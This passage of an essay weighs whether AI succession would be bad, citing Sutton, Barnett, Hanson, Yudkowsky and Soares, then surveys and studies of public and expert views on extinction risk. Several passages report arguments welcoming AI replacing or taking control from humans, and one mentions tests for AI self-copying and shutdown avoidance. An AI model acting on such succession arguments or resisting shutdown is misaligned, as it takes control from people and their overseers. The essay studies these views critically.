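Hanson expects human values to change greatly even without AI, and mostly not because people find good reasons to change them. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz recounts an exchange about this between Hanson and the researcher Katja Grace. Grace didn't mind tastes in food changing as long as people still had food they liked, but she worried about AI systems that wanted only profit. Hanson replied that people already want profit. They do, but mostly so that they can buy other things. Profit would be pointless in a world where companies traded forever and nobody enjoyed the proceeds. If human values are drifting towards something we would hate, we should worry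 about our human descendants as well as AI.

### Sutton on succession

Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, the highest in computer science, thinks succession is inevitable. When Patel and Sutton discussed it on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in 2025, Sutton gave an argument in four steps:

1. No government or organisation can decide for all of humanity how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works.
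3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Patel accepted all four steps. The last step is open to doubt, because the cleverest people don't run most countries, though a much larger gap in intelligence might matter more. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that succession will happen, and Sutton agrees that succession could turn out badly.

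Sutton welcomes succession by AI because he sees it as one of the great stages of the universe, after stars, planets and life. In *The future of AI*, he urges people to embrace it with courage and pride. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas he expects us to understand the minds we design and so be able to change them. But his account of design doesn't fit present AI systems well, since developers train them without fully understanding how they work.

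Sutton told Patel that we can choose whether to see AI systems as our offspring or as something alien. Patel replied that kinship isn't enough, because the Nazis were human and nobody should happily leave the world to a generation of them. He thought we should treat AI as good parents treat children, trying to make them honest and unwilling to do harm without planning their whole lives. Sutton doubted that everyone could agree on universal values, but said any change should be voluntary.

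An AI that killed everyone would break that condition, and so would a company that put AI in charge of a country without asking its citizens. Yet Sutton has also imagined AI systems taking over and killing us all, and asked, "is it so bad?" Yudkowsky and Soares quote the remark in "Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?", part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Sutton was arguing that it is arrogant to think our form of life should last for ever. But people can accept that humanity will end one day and still object to being killed.

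### Barnett on the case for delay

Matthew Barnett, who wants AI sooner partly for its medical benefits, starts from a principle that many effective altruists share. With some caveats, he is comfortable with humans losing control, and he thinks that insisting on human control is an arbitrary preference for our own species, often called speciesism. He is not indifferent to killing, and says that the deaths of everyone now alive would be a disaster. His target is what he regards as the standard case for delaying AI, which relies on Bostrom's argument from the far future. His objection runs roughly as follows:

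1. The standard case treats extinction by AI like an asteroid strike that destroys almost all future value, so that even a small cut in the risk is worth a long delay.
2. An asteroid might leave no civilisation behind, but AI systems that replaced us could build their own.
3. Welfare counts equally, whatever kind of being has it.
4. AI systems could have welfare.
5. Nobody has shown that their civilisation would contain less welfare than ours.
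6. So replacement isn't clearly a loss from an impartial point of view, and people who assume that it is are relying on a preference for humans.

Barnett accepts that someone could make an impartial case for delay by arguing that AI systems would feel nothing or would cause immense suffering, but he complains that effective altruists rarely make that case in any detail.

### Would AI systems have welfare?

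Many effective altruists are functionalists, who think that having a mind depends on how something processes information, not on having a biological brain. If they are right, a computer could be conscious. Barnett also gives moral weight to preferences. He expects companies to build AI systems that act much like people and have complex preferences, and points out that many arguments for AI risk already assume this. If AI systems had no preferences, he says, there would be less reason to fear them and less reason to care about them.

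However, a system can pursue a goal without caring about it in any way that matters morally. A chess program picks moves that help it win, but nobody thinks it minds losing. An AI with only goals of this kind could still be dangerous, so the danger isn't evidence that the AI has welfare. One reader asked Barnett whether a thermostat or a plant that grows towards the light has preferences. Barnett was confident that future AI systems would have far more meaningful preferences than either, but he agreed that the question is open.

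### What would they do with the world?

Barnett says we know so little about an AI civilisation that we should suspend judgement about whether it would be better or worse than ours. But uncertainty doesn't make the two equal in expected value. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50% chance that AI systems can feel anything, and if they can, a 20% chance that they create as much welfare as humans would have. Suppose also that they otherwise create none. Replacement would then preserve a tenth of the value on average (0.5 × 0.2) and lose the rest. On these numbers, Bostrom's tiny cut in the risk would still save the equivalent of 90 million lives on average, rather than 100 million.

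If AI systems could create ten times as much welfare as humans, perhaps because digital minds need fewer resources, replacement would have the same expected value as a human future (0.5 × 0.2 × 10 = 1). But people who stayed in control could also create digital minds, after taking time to find out whether such minds feel anything. If there were a one-in-ten chance that they would do this equally well, the human future would have an expected value of 1.9 (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10), and replacement would lose nearly half of it.

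Humans might treat digital minds as badly as they treat farmed chickens. This possibility is probably the best impartial reason to doubt that human control would be better, and nobody knows how likely it is. So Barnett is right that the standard case needs a further argument about what AI systems would do, but an impartial person who gives that argument isn't secretly relying on speciesism.

### Preferring humans

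More simply, the mother can reply to Barnett that she does prefer humans. The British philosopher Bernard Williams defended this attitude in *The Human Prejudice* (2006). He argued that the universe has no point of view from which humans matter more or less than anything else, and that our concern for one another therefore needs no justification from it. He imagined wise and benevolent aliens concluding that the world would be better without us. Williams thought the only question left for a human who agreed with them was which side that person was on.

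Hanson compares partiality towards humans with partiality towards one's own race or gender. After a series of conversations about AI risk, he noticed that people who felt more partial to humans also tended to see AI systems as selfish, deceptive and likely to revolt together. He thinks people who distrust foreigners show a similar pattern. He admits that either attitude could cause the other, since someone who first concludes that AI is dangerous may then feel less friendly towards it.

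Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* offers a psychological explanation of the opposite view. It suggests that the progress and risks of AI are painful to think about, so people may be drawn to ideas that make our replacement seem desirable, heroic or inevitable. Even if Hanson and Kulveit are both right about the psychology, their explanations don't show whether replacement would be bad.

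Partiality doesn't always count as prejudice. Nobody objects when the mother spends more on her own children than on other people's, but people would object if she tried to keep the other children out of school. Her partiality seems acceptable because it comes from a real relationship and respects other children's rights. Partiality towards humans is harder to defend this way, because she has no relationship with most humans. Barnett is partial to his family, his friends and many other people alive today, but he thinks valuing the species in the abstract is like valuing a nation above the people who live in it.

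However, the AI systems that might replace us don't exist yet, so people who decide not to build them don't violate anyone's rights, just as a couple who decide against a third child don't discriminate against that child. The charge of prejudice is more serious once there are AI systems that can feel. Hanson describes alignment as enslavement or mind control. Anyone who owned, altered or deleted a conscious AI would need a better justification than that it wasn't human.

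Barnett also doubts that most people care much about the human species. He asks us to compare two futures. In one, everyone alive gets another hundred years in a utopia and then dies painlessly, after which sentient aliens settle the world. In the other, everyone has two hellish years and a painful death, and new humans replace them. He expects most people to choose the first future. They probably would, but this shows only that there are limits to what they would sacrifice for humanity's survival. To test whether they value it at all, we could offer everyone the hundred good years either way and ask whether their grandchildren or the aliens should inherit the world, and few grandparents would be indifferent.

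### Caring about other minds too

Yudkowsky and Soares oppose replacement by AI without relying on a preference for humans. In the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement, they say they care about minds in general, including minds that run on transistors and have values nothing like ours. They want humanity to build superintelligence one day, but they don't think an AI built in the present rush would fill the universe with flourishing minds, human or otherwise.

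They argue that an intelligent being can lack concern for other minds, just as it can lack any other value. Soares imagines an ant queen who is sentient herself but would gladly kill every human for resources. Humans who learn that she has feelings may wish her well, but their goodwill doesn't make her care about them. Similarly, an AI could be brilliant, and even conscious, without caring whether anyone else is happy.

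In another of his stories, an engineer takes comfort in the thought that an AI's values probably won't be simple. The AI then kills everyone, tears apart the stars and uses them to fill galaxies with elaborate puppet shows. The shows satisfy drives the AI acquired in training, but they have no audience, and the AI feels nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that anyone who wants a universe of many different minds can't give control of it to a mind that would leave no room for the others.

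If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about what such an AI would do, replacement would be terrible even on Barnett's principle that all welfare counts equally. But they rely partly on the claim that most *possible* minds don't care about others, and developers don't pick a mind at random. Barnett points out that human data and training methods will shape AI systems, and Hanson expects them to share many of our values and habits of thought. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that a system can learn to describe kindness, and to act kindly when that is rewarded, without being kind. Nobody can yet inspect a system's motives well enough to settle this, so their case against replacement depends on a disputed forecast. The mother would object to being replaced even by kind machines, so her case doesn't depend on that forecast.

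### When the forecasts agree

Suppose the mother and Barnett both assign a 10% chance to a future in which AI systems run the world and flourish, nobody dies early, and the human population gradually dies out. To her, this is a 10% chance of catastrophe, because her family line, her church and her country would end. Barnett has compared replacement by AI to one generation giving way to the next, and might not consider it a catastrophe. They could therefore disagree about whether to prevent this future even if they agreed about everything that would happen in it.

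The same difference can affect how we read surveys. The AI Impacts question covers disempowerment as well as extinction, so a researcher who answers 10% has said how likely they think such an outcome is, but not how bad they think it would be.

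## What people turn out to value

Barnett says most people care little about the human species, and Parfit guessed that most would think the first 99% of deaths made a bigger difference than the last 1%. Both relied mainly on intuition. Psychologists and pollsters have since asked the public similar questions.

### Parfit's comparison

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Schubert, Caviola and Faber adapted Parfit's example for 1,251 British adults. In the plain version, participants compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. The researchers used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make it easier to believe that humanity could recover.

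Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then said whether the difference "in terms of badness" was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying or between 80% and 100% dying. Schubert and his colleagues say that someone who picks the second difference finds extinction *uniquely bad*. Only 23% of the British participants did, so Parfit was right that most people would pick the first.

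Other participants saw one of four altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, nobody died but people became unable to have children. A third added a reminder that humanity could have a long future if it recovered, and none if it died out. The last described that future as better than today in every conceivable way, with no war, crime or depression. The researchers repeated the study with 855 Americans. They also gave the unaltered and perfect-future versions to 196 Oxford students and to 71 people who called reducing existential risk their most important cause.

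| Version | British adults | US adults | Oxford students | Existential risk supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | | |
| Sterility instead of death | 47% | 29% | | |
| Reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% | | |
| Perfect future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

These percentages leave out anyone who ranked the outcomes differently. In the plain version, that was 17% of the British adults and a third of the students.

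Schubert and colleagues think people focus on the victims and forget the long-term consequences, so answers given without a reminder may not be people's considered views. In both national samples, people who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. But the reminder covered only one side of the question, and a reminder to picture each victim's death might have moved participants the other way. Even when reminded of the long-term consequences, half the British participants and most of the Americans still thought the first 80% of deaths made the bigger difference.

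The 77% also shouldn't be taken as support for longtermism. People in that version were told that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, which matters to someone who cares about tradition even if they give no weight to the number of future lives. They were also promised a future that nobody can guarantee.

The sterility version is the closest to Scheffler's infertile world, but participants compared everyone becoming sterile with 80% becoming sterile, which would itself be a terrible loss. So the 29% among Americans doesn't mean that the other 71% would be indifferent to human extinction.

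Schubert and his colleagues also asked a separate group of 183 Americans directly about extinction, and 78% called it bad. When asked whether a new happy person makes the world better, the same group averaged 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to neutral. Caviola and other researchers later ran nine experiments with 5,776 people, and reported in *Population ethical intuitions* (2022) that participants thought it good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones. The public therefore doesn't clearly share the intuition of neutrality, though people can think a new happy life is good without thinking that anyone should give up much to create one.

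### First on its own, sixth on a list

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports two surveys of Americans. In July 2022, 63% of 185 respondents agreed that governments and society should put reducing the risk of human extinction ahead of everything else. In March 2024, 251 other respondents ranked eight issues, and extinction came sixth, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. The first survey's question listed no competing issues, which makes it easier to agree that extinction should come first.

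The median American in the 2022 group put the chance of extinction at 5% within a hundred years, and the median among 143 people in China put it at 15% this century, so the ranking doesn't mean that people think extinction is very unlikely. But when the researchers asked how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it became the top priority, the medians were 30% and 40%. A 30% chance of extinction would mean 2.4 billion deaths on average, so people who would put preventing extinction first only at that level of risk are not simply adding up lives, even the lives of people alive today.

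Coleman and colleagues tried to change this in two experiments. In the first, 1,000 Americans said how likely extinction would have to be for preventing it to become the top priority. Half of them first answered the same question about a city of a million people, which lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%. Yet both groups then divided limited resources between preventing extinction and issues such as health care in almost the same way.

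In the second experiment, some participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of a disaster by its size. The training didn't change their priorities either. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%, compared with 12% for participants without it.

The researchers' own figures give some reason to doubt their suggestion that people's priorities may be fairly fixed. On a scale from −3 (strongly favour the everyday issue) to +3 (strongly favour preventing extinction), the untrained participants averaged −0.68 in March 2023. Two months earlier, the group that hadn't thought about the city had averaged +0.54. The questions before this one differed between the two experiments, which may have affected people's answers more than either lesson did.

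People do seem to agree that reducing the risk is mainly the job of governments. Asked to rate on a scale from 1 to 7 who could meaningfully reduce it, they gave governments an average of 5.8 and typical citizens 3.0. The most strongly endorsed reasons why extinction would be bad included the loss of human progress, the pain of the people dying, and the failure of a duty to protect future generations. The researchers supplied the list of reasons, but people who cared only about those now alive would have had little reason to rate the duty to future generations highly.

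None of this is specific to AI. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 American adults that August to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic. Someone who ranks extinction sixth with nuclear war in mind might rank extinction from AI higher or lower.

### How many people fear AI

The share of people who fear extinction from AI depends heavily on the question asked. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026) reports that 73% of Americans are concerned about a potential threat to human survival, but that figure could include people who put the risk at 2%.

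On 13–15 September, the research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico. Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% saw a moderate one. The Express Tribune's headline, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), is true only if we include the people who chose "moderate".

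Roy Morgan surveyed 3,543 people in Australia on 2–4 October 2025 and found that 25% believed AI presented a risk of human extinction within twenty years, up from 20% two years earlier (*Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves*, 2025).

Even people who worry about extinction usually worry more about other things. In a YouGov survey about technology in general, 41% of Americans were concerned that some technology would end the human race, while 84% were concerned about misinformation, 83% about privacy and 79% about children's development. Participants in experiments by Hoes and Gilardi similarly thought AI's immediate harms were more likely than its existential ones.

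The clearest example of people expecting extinction from AI without treating AI as a priority comes from a survey of 3,008 registered American voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. According to The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), 27% said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI off their list. Only about 2% both thought extinction likely and listed AI, so most of the 6% must have had other reasons for listing it, such as jobs.

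But it is too strong to say that voters don't care about AI. A voter asked to pick two issues may name rent and health care because she expects politicians to act on them this year. The survey also came before the September warnings and OpenAI's disclosure of the break-in at Hugging Face. Blue Rose Research (2026) ranked AI 29th out of 39 issues for American voters, but found that it had risen in importance more than any other issue over a year.

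People can also give extinction risk from AI a low priority because they doubt that AI will cause extinction. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examines the reasons people gave for rejecting the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction. The most common reason was that other problems mattered more, and 23% of them didn't believe AI would cause extinction.

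### Slow down, but don't stop

Several polls in the autumn of 2026 asked Americans about the pace of AI. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* covers a poll by Reuters and Ipsos, and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) covers one by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. The table lists them with the Politico poll.

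| Poll | Who answered | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico, 13–15 September (Blaze Media) | 2,064 US adults | Pause AI development, or continue | Pause 48%, continue 31% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, ended 20 September (The Straits Times) | 1,277 US adults | Slowing AI development would be good, or bad | Good 55%, bad 13% |
| The same | The same | More important to develop AI safely, or to stay ahead of other countries | Safely 73%, ahead 23% |
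| AP-NORC, reported 8 October (Los Angeles Times) | US adults | AI is developing too fast, about right, or too slow | 64%, 27%, 8% |

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, conducted on 16–18 September, in which very few wanted to stop AI completely. Most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China, and people also hoped it would lead to medical discoveries. Someone can want AI to slow down and also want to beat China, but a government may not be able to do both.

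Support for a ban is harder to interpret. Common Dreams reported that 68% of voters backed a bill by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar for a pause, well above the 48% who chose a pause in Politico's poll the same month. The first poll asked voters about a named bill, while Politico's asked adults, a broader group, to choose between pausing and continuing.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, found in its own survey that two-thirds of American adults think advanced AI is likely to cause "significant harm to humanity" if companies develop it without proper safeguards. People who want safeguards but no ban could also agree with that.

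In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 people said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. These results are evidence against the idea that ordinary people would accept AI succession, but they are consistent with the view that jobs should come first.

### The risk people would accept

Few surveys ask what probability of catastrophe people would accept in return for what AI might give them. An Australian survey of 933 people in 2025 came close. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, writes that half of them would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

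By Bostrom's simplest rule, that is a very good offer. A person with 40 years left would lose about five months on average from a 1% risk of death and gain nearly 20 years. Under that rule, she could accept a risk of up to 33% for the extra years alone. Half of these Australians did not rule out a 1% risk. Those who did may misjudge their own interests, or they may care about something besides their own life expectancy, such as their children, humanity's survival or not gambling with other people's lives. Some may not have believed in the 20 years. We can't tell which from the answers alone.

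Noetel also reports that 80% would support a ten-year delay in advanced AI to cut catastrophic risk from 5% to 0.5%. If catastrophe means everyone dies, the delay would save 360 million people on average. Around 620 million people would die during those ten years, so someone who counted only people alive today and expected superintelligence to prevent all of those deaths should refuse the delay. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to each life, the delay would be worth it.

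Most people in the survey supported even a 50-year delay, although many of them would die before it ended. They may have been thinking of their grandchildren. But as Noetel describes the choice, respondents were told about the danger a delay would reduce and not about the cures it would postpone, and people accept a delay more readily when they aren't told what they would lose by waiting.

Noetel's largest figure, that 94% expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, is the least informative, because almost anyone would say yes to that. To learn how much safety matters to people, researchers have to ask what they would give up for it. Noetel also uses the results to argue for mandatory safety testing, so the questions deserve a close look, but that doesn't justify dismissing the answers.

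### What people say and what they do

Barnett distrusts what people say they care about and looks instead at how they spend their time and money. He writes that they spend both on themselves and their families and hardly think about the human species, so effective altruists are unusual in caring so much about extinction. He meant to show the same thing with a thought experiment that offers a choice between a century of utopia followed by extinction and two hellish years followed by new humans.

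That choice doesn't show whether people would give up six months of life or ten years to keep the species going. The person Barnett was arguing with thought total utilitarianism was silly but still valued humanity's survival a fair amount, and nothing in the example makes those attitudes inconsistent.

Private spending is also poor evidence of how much people value humanity's survival. Suppose the mother would pay a million dollars, if she had it, to be certain that humanity survived. A year of campaigning that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion would then be worth a tenth of a cent to her, so she would spend her Saturdays with her father instead. She would do the same if she didn't care about humanity's survival at all. Her spending on her family is strong evidence of how much she loves them, because that money makes a difference to them.

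Governments can do more about extinction than an individual can, so their behaviour is more revealing. Bostrom claimed that they act more for their present citizens than for all possible people. As evidence, he pointed out on LessWrong that they spend far less on climate change and nuclear waste than on amenities for people alive now. They also leave large debts, so he thought they might even be taking more from future generations than they give. He added that Toby Ord and others had tried to get British policymakers to consider future people more, with very limited success.

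Discounting seems to support him. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a government values a benefit a century away at about 1/19 of the same benefit today, and at 7% it values it at less than 1/800. Falling birth rates in most of the world could also support him, since we wouldn't expect them if people badly wanted their line to continue.

A critic in the same discussion thought Bostrom had this backwards. Governments write climate rules that plan for decades and nuclear waste rules that plan for centuries. The critic argued that governments neglect the distant future mostly because they can't predict it, and that extinction is an exception because everyone knows what it would mean for a country. He was confident that nearly any politician would be horrified at the thought of everyone becoming infertile, even if people otherwise lived out happy lives.

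Most of these facts are consistent with either view. Parents who take out a mortgage may care very much about the children who will inherit the house. A couple can stop at one child because flats are expensive, knowing that humanity won't end as a result. Discount rates partly reflect what else the money could earn, and needn't mean that later people count for less.

Nuclear waste is the best example for both the critic and Bostrom. In 2008, the US Environmental Protection Agency limited the radiation that a planned store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada could release over a million years, to protect people living that far in the future. But the country still has no permanent store for the spent fuel from its power stations, because politicians were unwilling to upset voters in Nevada.

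The critic's explanation also has a weak point. If governments neglect the future only because it is hard to predict, they should still spend heavily to prevent extinction, but they spend very little. The critic could answer that they have doubted the danger or expected other countries to pay. Both answers are plausible, but if either is right, the budgets are not evidence that governments care about the future.

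His stronger point was that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. Bostrom was comparing two simple descriptions of governments, and he may well have picked the more accurate one. But a description can fit most of a government's budget and still be badly wrong about extinction. The surveys suggest that it would be wrong about voters. Most of them call extinction bad, and many cite a duty to later generations, although they want hospitals improved first.

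Another participant pointed out that a person-affecting view can take this into account. If living people want humanity to continue, its survival is good for them because it fulfils something *they* want. How much it counts then depends on how many people want it and how strongly. Surveys have begun to measure how many do, but hardly anyone has measured how strongly they want it.

### Does a value count if people seldom act on it?

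A man says he loves his brother but never returns his calls. After a few years, most of us would stop believing him. Another man says he would give his brother a kidney, and his brother has never needed one. He hasn't acted on this either, but we have no reason to doubt him.

Samuel Scheffler's essay *Valuing* helps explain the difference. To value something, he argues, a person must believe it is valuable, be open to feelings about it, such as grief at its loss, and think those feelings fitting. She must also be disposed to treat it as a reason for action when it is relevant to a decision. So someone can value a thing for years without doing anything about it, if no such decision comes up.

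Most people have rarely had a choice that would noticeably affect humanity's survival. The quarter of voters who think AI is likely to end humanity but don't count it among their top two issues are harder to excuse, because an election gives them a chance to act. Even so, some of them may think that no candidate would make a difference.

People's refusal to give up every weekend is no reason to doubt that they value humanity's survival. A fairer test would be whether they would pay for something cheap that they believed would work. Shulman and Thornley's AI measures would cost each American about $3 a year. If people who call extinction terrible refused to pay that, while believing it would lower the risk, we could reasonably doubt that they value humanity's survival.

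## How far values explain disagreement about AI risk

Suppose the mother's neighbour would also pay $3 a year for AI safety, but he wants companies to build superintelligence soon and she doesn't want them to build it at all. He may see less danger in it than she does. Or he may agree with her about the danger and care more about what AI could give him. Anyone who wants to settle the argument needs to know which explanation is right, since new evidence could change his mind about the danger but might not change what he wants.

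### The same risk, opposite decisions

Values can produce this disagreement on their own. Suppose people must choose between building superintelligence now and never building it. If it goes well, each person gains B. If it goes badly, everyone dies and each person loses L. When the chance of disaster is p, building is better on average if

(1 − p) × B > p × L

so p must be below B/(B + L). Bostrom's rule is the special case in which people care only about their own years of life.

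Suppose the mother and her neighbour both put the risk of extinction at 10%, and both think that superintelligence would otherwise add 20 years to the 40 that the average person has left. The neighbour gives no weight to humanity's survival. He counts extinction as a loss of 40 years per person, so the highest risk he should accept is 20/60, or 33%, and he should want to build superintelligence. The mother also wants humanity to continue, and she values this at ten times all the years that people now alive have left. She counts extinction as a loss of 440 years per person (40 + 10 × 40), so the highest risk she should accept is 20/460, or 4.3%, and she should refuse.

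The table gives the highest risk worth taking for other weights and for a much larger gain. The 1,360 extra years are Bostrom's 1,400 minus the present 40.

| Weight on humanity's survival | 20 extra years | 1,360 extra years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 97% |
| Ten times all remaining life | 4.3% | 76% |
| 1,000 times all remaining life | 0.05% | 3.3% |

Beliefs about the gain matter as much as values do. If someone convinced the mother that superintelligence would add 1,360 years, her limit would rise from 4.3% to 76%, and she should want to build it even though her values hadn't changed. At a 10% risk, she should refuse 20 extra years if her weight on survival is above 3.5, but she should refuse 1,360 extra years only if it is above 305. So two people who agree about the risk but disagree about building superintelligence may have the same values and differ only in how many years they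 expect the medicine to add.

Some values don't fit the formula. A person who thinks no company may risk other people's lives without asking them could accept every number in the table and still object. The prospect of more years of life wouldn't answer her objection, but a fair vote might.

### A 5% chance of losing everyone

A 5% chance that everyone dies and the certain death of a random 5% of people both mean 400 million deaths on average. Someone who counts only living people, and counts them equally, should therefore think the two outcomes equally bad. A longtermist thinks the chance of extinction is far worse, and so does the mother if she gives humanity's survival a weight of ten. For her, a 0.45% chance of extinction is as bad as the certain death of 5% of people.

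Concern for her family could support either choice. With a 5% risk of extinction, a household of four has a 95% chance that nobody in it dies. If 5% of people are certain to die at random, that chance falls to about 81% (0.95⁴). A parent who most wants to keep the household together might therefore prefer the risk of extinction. A parent who most wants the family line to continue should prefer the certain deaths, because all four family members would die in only about one case in 160,000.

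The weight people give to humanity's survival affects what they would do to stop AI. Suppose a government could enforce a worldwide ban that removed a 2% risk of extinction, but enforcing it carried a 10% chance of a war that killed 30% of humanity. On average, the ban would prevent 160 million deaths and cause 240 million. Someone who counts only the lives of people alive today should oppose it. If they also valued humanity's survival at ten times those lives, removing the risk would be worth as much as preventing 1.76 billion deaths, and the ban would look justified. Many people would still refuse to risk a war that could kill billions, even if the averages favored the ban.

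### What podcast guests disagree about

People who argue about AI in public may not be disagreeing in this way. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the sources of disagreement in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, which often hosts leading AI researchers and executives. They had language models break each guest's argument into a conclusion and the premises behind it, then sort the premises into five types:

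- factual premises, about what is true now or was true in the past;
- forecasts, about what will happen;
- causal premises, about what leads to what;
- definitional premises, about what a term covers;
- evaluative premises, about what is good or bad.

The interviews, published between April 2018 and March 2026, contained 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 were pessimistic and 16 were neutral. The models paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one from a different speaker and classified each pair by whether one person could hold both views. They classified 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs as incompatible.

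The models then looked for the premises on which the two arguments clashed, and for the *root* disagreements among them, meaning those that don't depend on any other. Take Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field who thinks people overstate the danger, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence for ever. The models found seven clashes between them, but only three roots:

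- whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up;
- whether well-behaved AI systems could stop the dangerous ones;
- whether people's record of finding countermeasures to new technologies is any guide when the first failure could be the last.

LeCun and Yampolskiy also disagree about whether developers can make AI obedient, but the models predicted that their argument over this would end if they agreed on how gradually AI will improve. Both men regard human extinction as unacceptable.

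For each type of premise, the table shows its average share of root disagreements and how common it was in the arguments about existential risk. The last two columns cover the podcast's debates about jobs and about AI companions.

| Type of premise | Existential risk: roots | Existential risk: all premises | Jobs: roots | Companions: roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 28.6% | 37.8% | 42.3% |
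| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% | 47.8% | 10.7% |
| Factual | 19.0% | 38.6% | 7.5% | 6.9% |
| Evaluative | 11.1% | 16.6% | 6.7% | 29.6% |
| Definitional | 4.0% | 5.5% | Under 1% | 10.4% |

Causal premises and forecasts account for about two-thirds of the root disagreements over existential risk, while evaluative premises account for about a ninth. Guests mentioned current facts most often, but they disagreed about them much less often than the number of factual premises would suggest.

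The figures for AI companions suggest that the method can find disagreements about values when speakers have them. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion app Replika, says such apps reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman doesn't dispute her measurements but thinks contact with real people is better, so all the root disagreements between them are about values. The debate about AI companions was small, though, with 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions.

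### What the percentages leave out

Koçak and colleagues studied a narrow group of people. Fridman chose the guests, and they tend to argue about science and technology on his programme. The evidence also looks bigger than it is, because the many pairs all come from the same 193 conclusions. Koçak and colleagues allowed for this in their statistics and still found a shortage of evaluative roots.

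Speakers also leave values unstated. The models had to infer 42.5% of the evaluative premises, compared with about 9% of the factual ones. Koçak and colleagues reply that their method recovers these missing premises and so doesn't treat silence as agreement. But when a guest doesn't say how bad extinction would be, the natural premise to infer is that it would be very bad. That premise could hide the difference between giving extinction a weight of ten and giving it a weight of 1,000.

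Two doctoral students checked whether the models had reconstructed 200 arguments correctly from summaries. They accepted 196 without reservation and found nothing invented. They did not check whether the models had classified the disagreements correctly.

The label "evaluative" also covers more than morality. For example, the models applied it to the investor Marc Andreessen's argument on the podcast that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. This is a standard for evidence, which someone could hold regardless of their views on future generations. So the share of root disagreements about *moral* values may be even lower than 11.1%.

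The most important limitation is that the conclusions are mostly about how dangerous AI is. People answer that question with forecasts and causal claims, so these naturally dominate. Values should matter more when people argue about what to do. One of the pairs on jobs fits this. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs, but Dalio wants governments to treat this as an emergency and Altman isn't worried. Two of their four root disagreements are causal and two are evaluative, including whether a change that benefits people on average still calls for urgent action. One pair is weak evidence, but nobody has done a similar count for arguments about pausing or banning AI.

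Values also matter when guests discuss AI succession. One argued that an AI that wiped us out would be less bad than a plague that killed everything on Earth, because the AI would probably have some higher purpose and let the universe go on doing something interesting. He and the mother would disagree even if they accepted the same forecast.

### Eight weeks of argument

Researchers can also ask opponents to work out why they disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in April and May 2023 and reported its findings in 2024 in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by other effective altruists. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records.

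The participants read, wrote and talked for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant 31. Over that time, the worried group's median estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap.

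They also looked for questions that events would answer by 2030 and whose answers would bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that these systems had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. But the forecasts implied that answering even one of the best questions would close only about 5% of the gap on average. The sceptics said that real demonstrations of danger would change their views more than theory would. The break-ins of 2026 come closer to such a demonstration than anything the sceptics could have seen in 2023.

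The groups agreed more than their headline figures suggest. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics' median date was 2450. The worried group put the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being over the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%.

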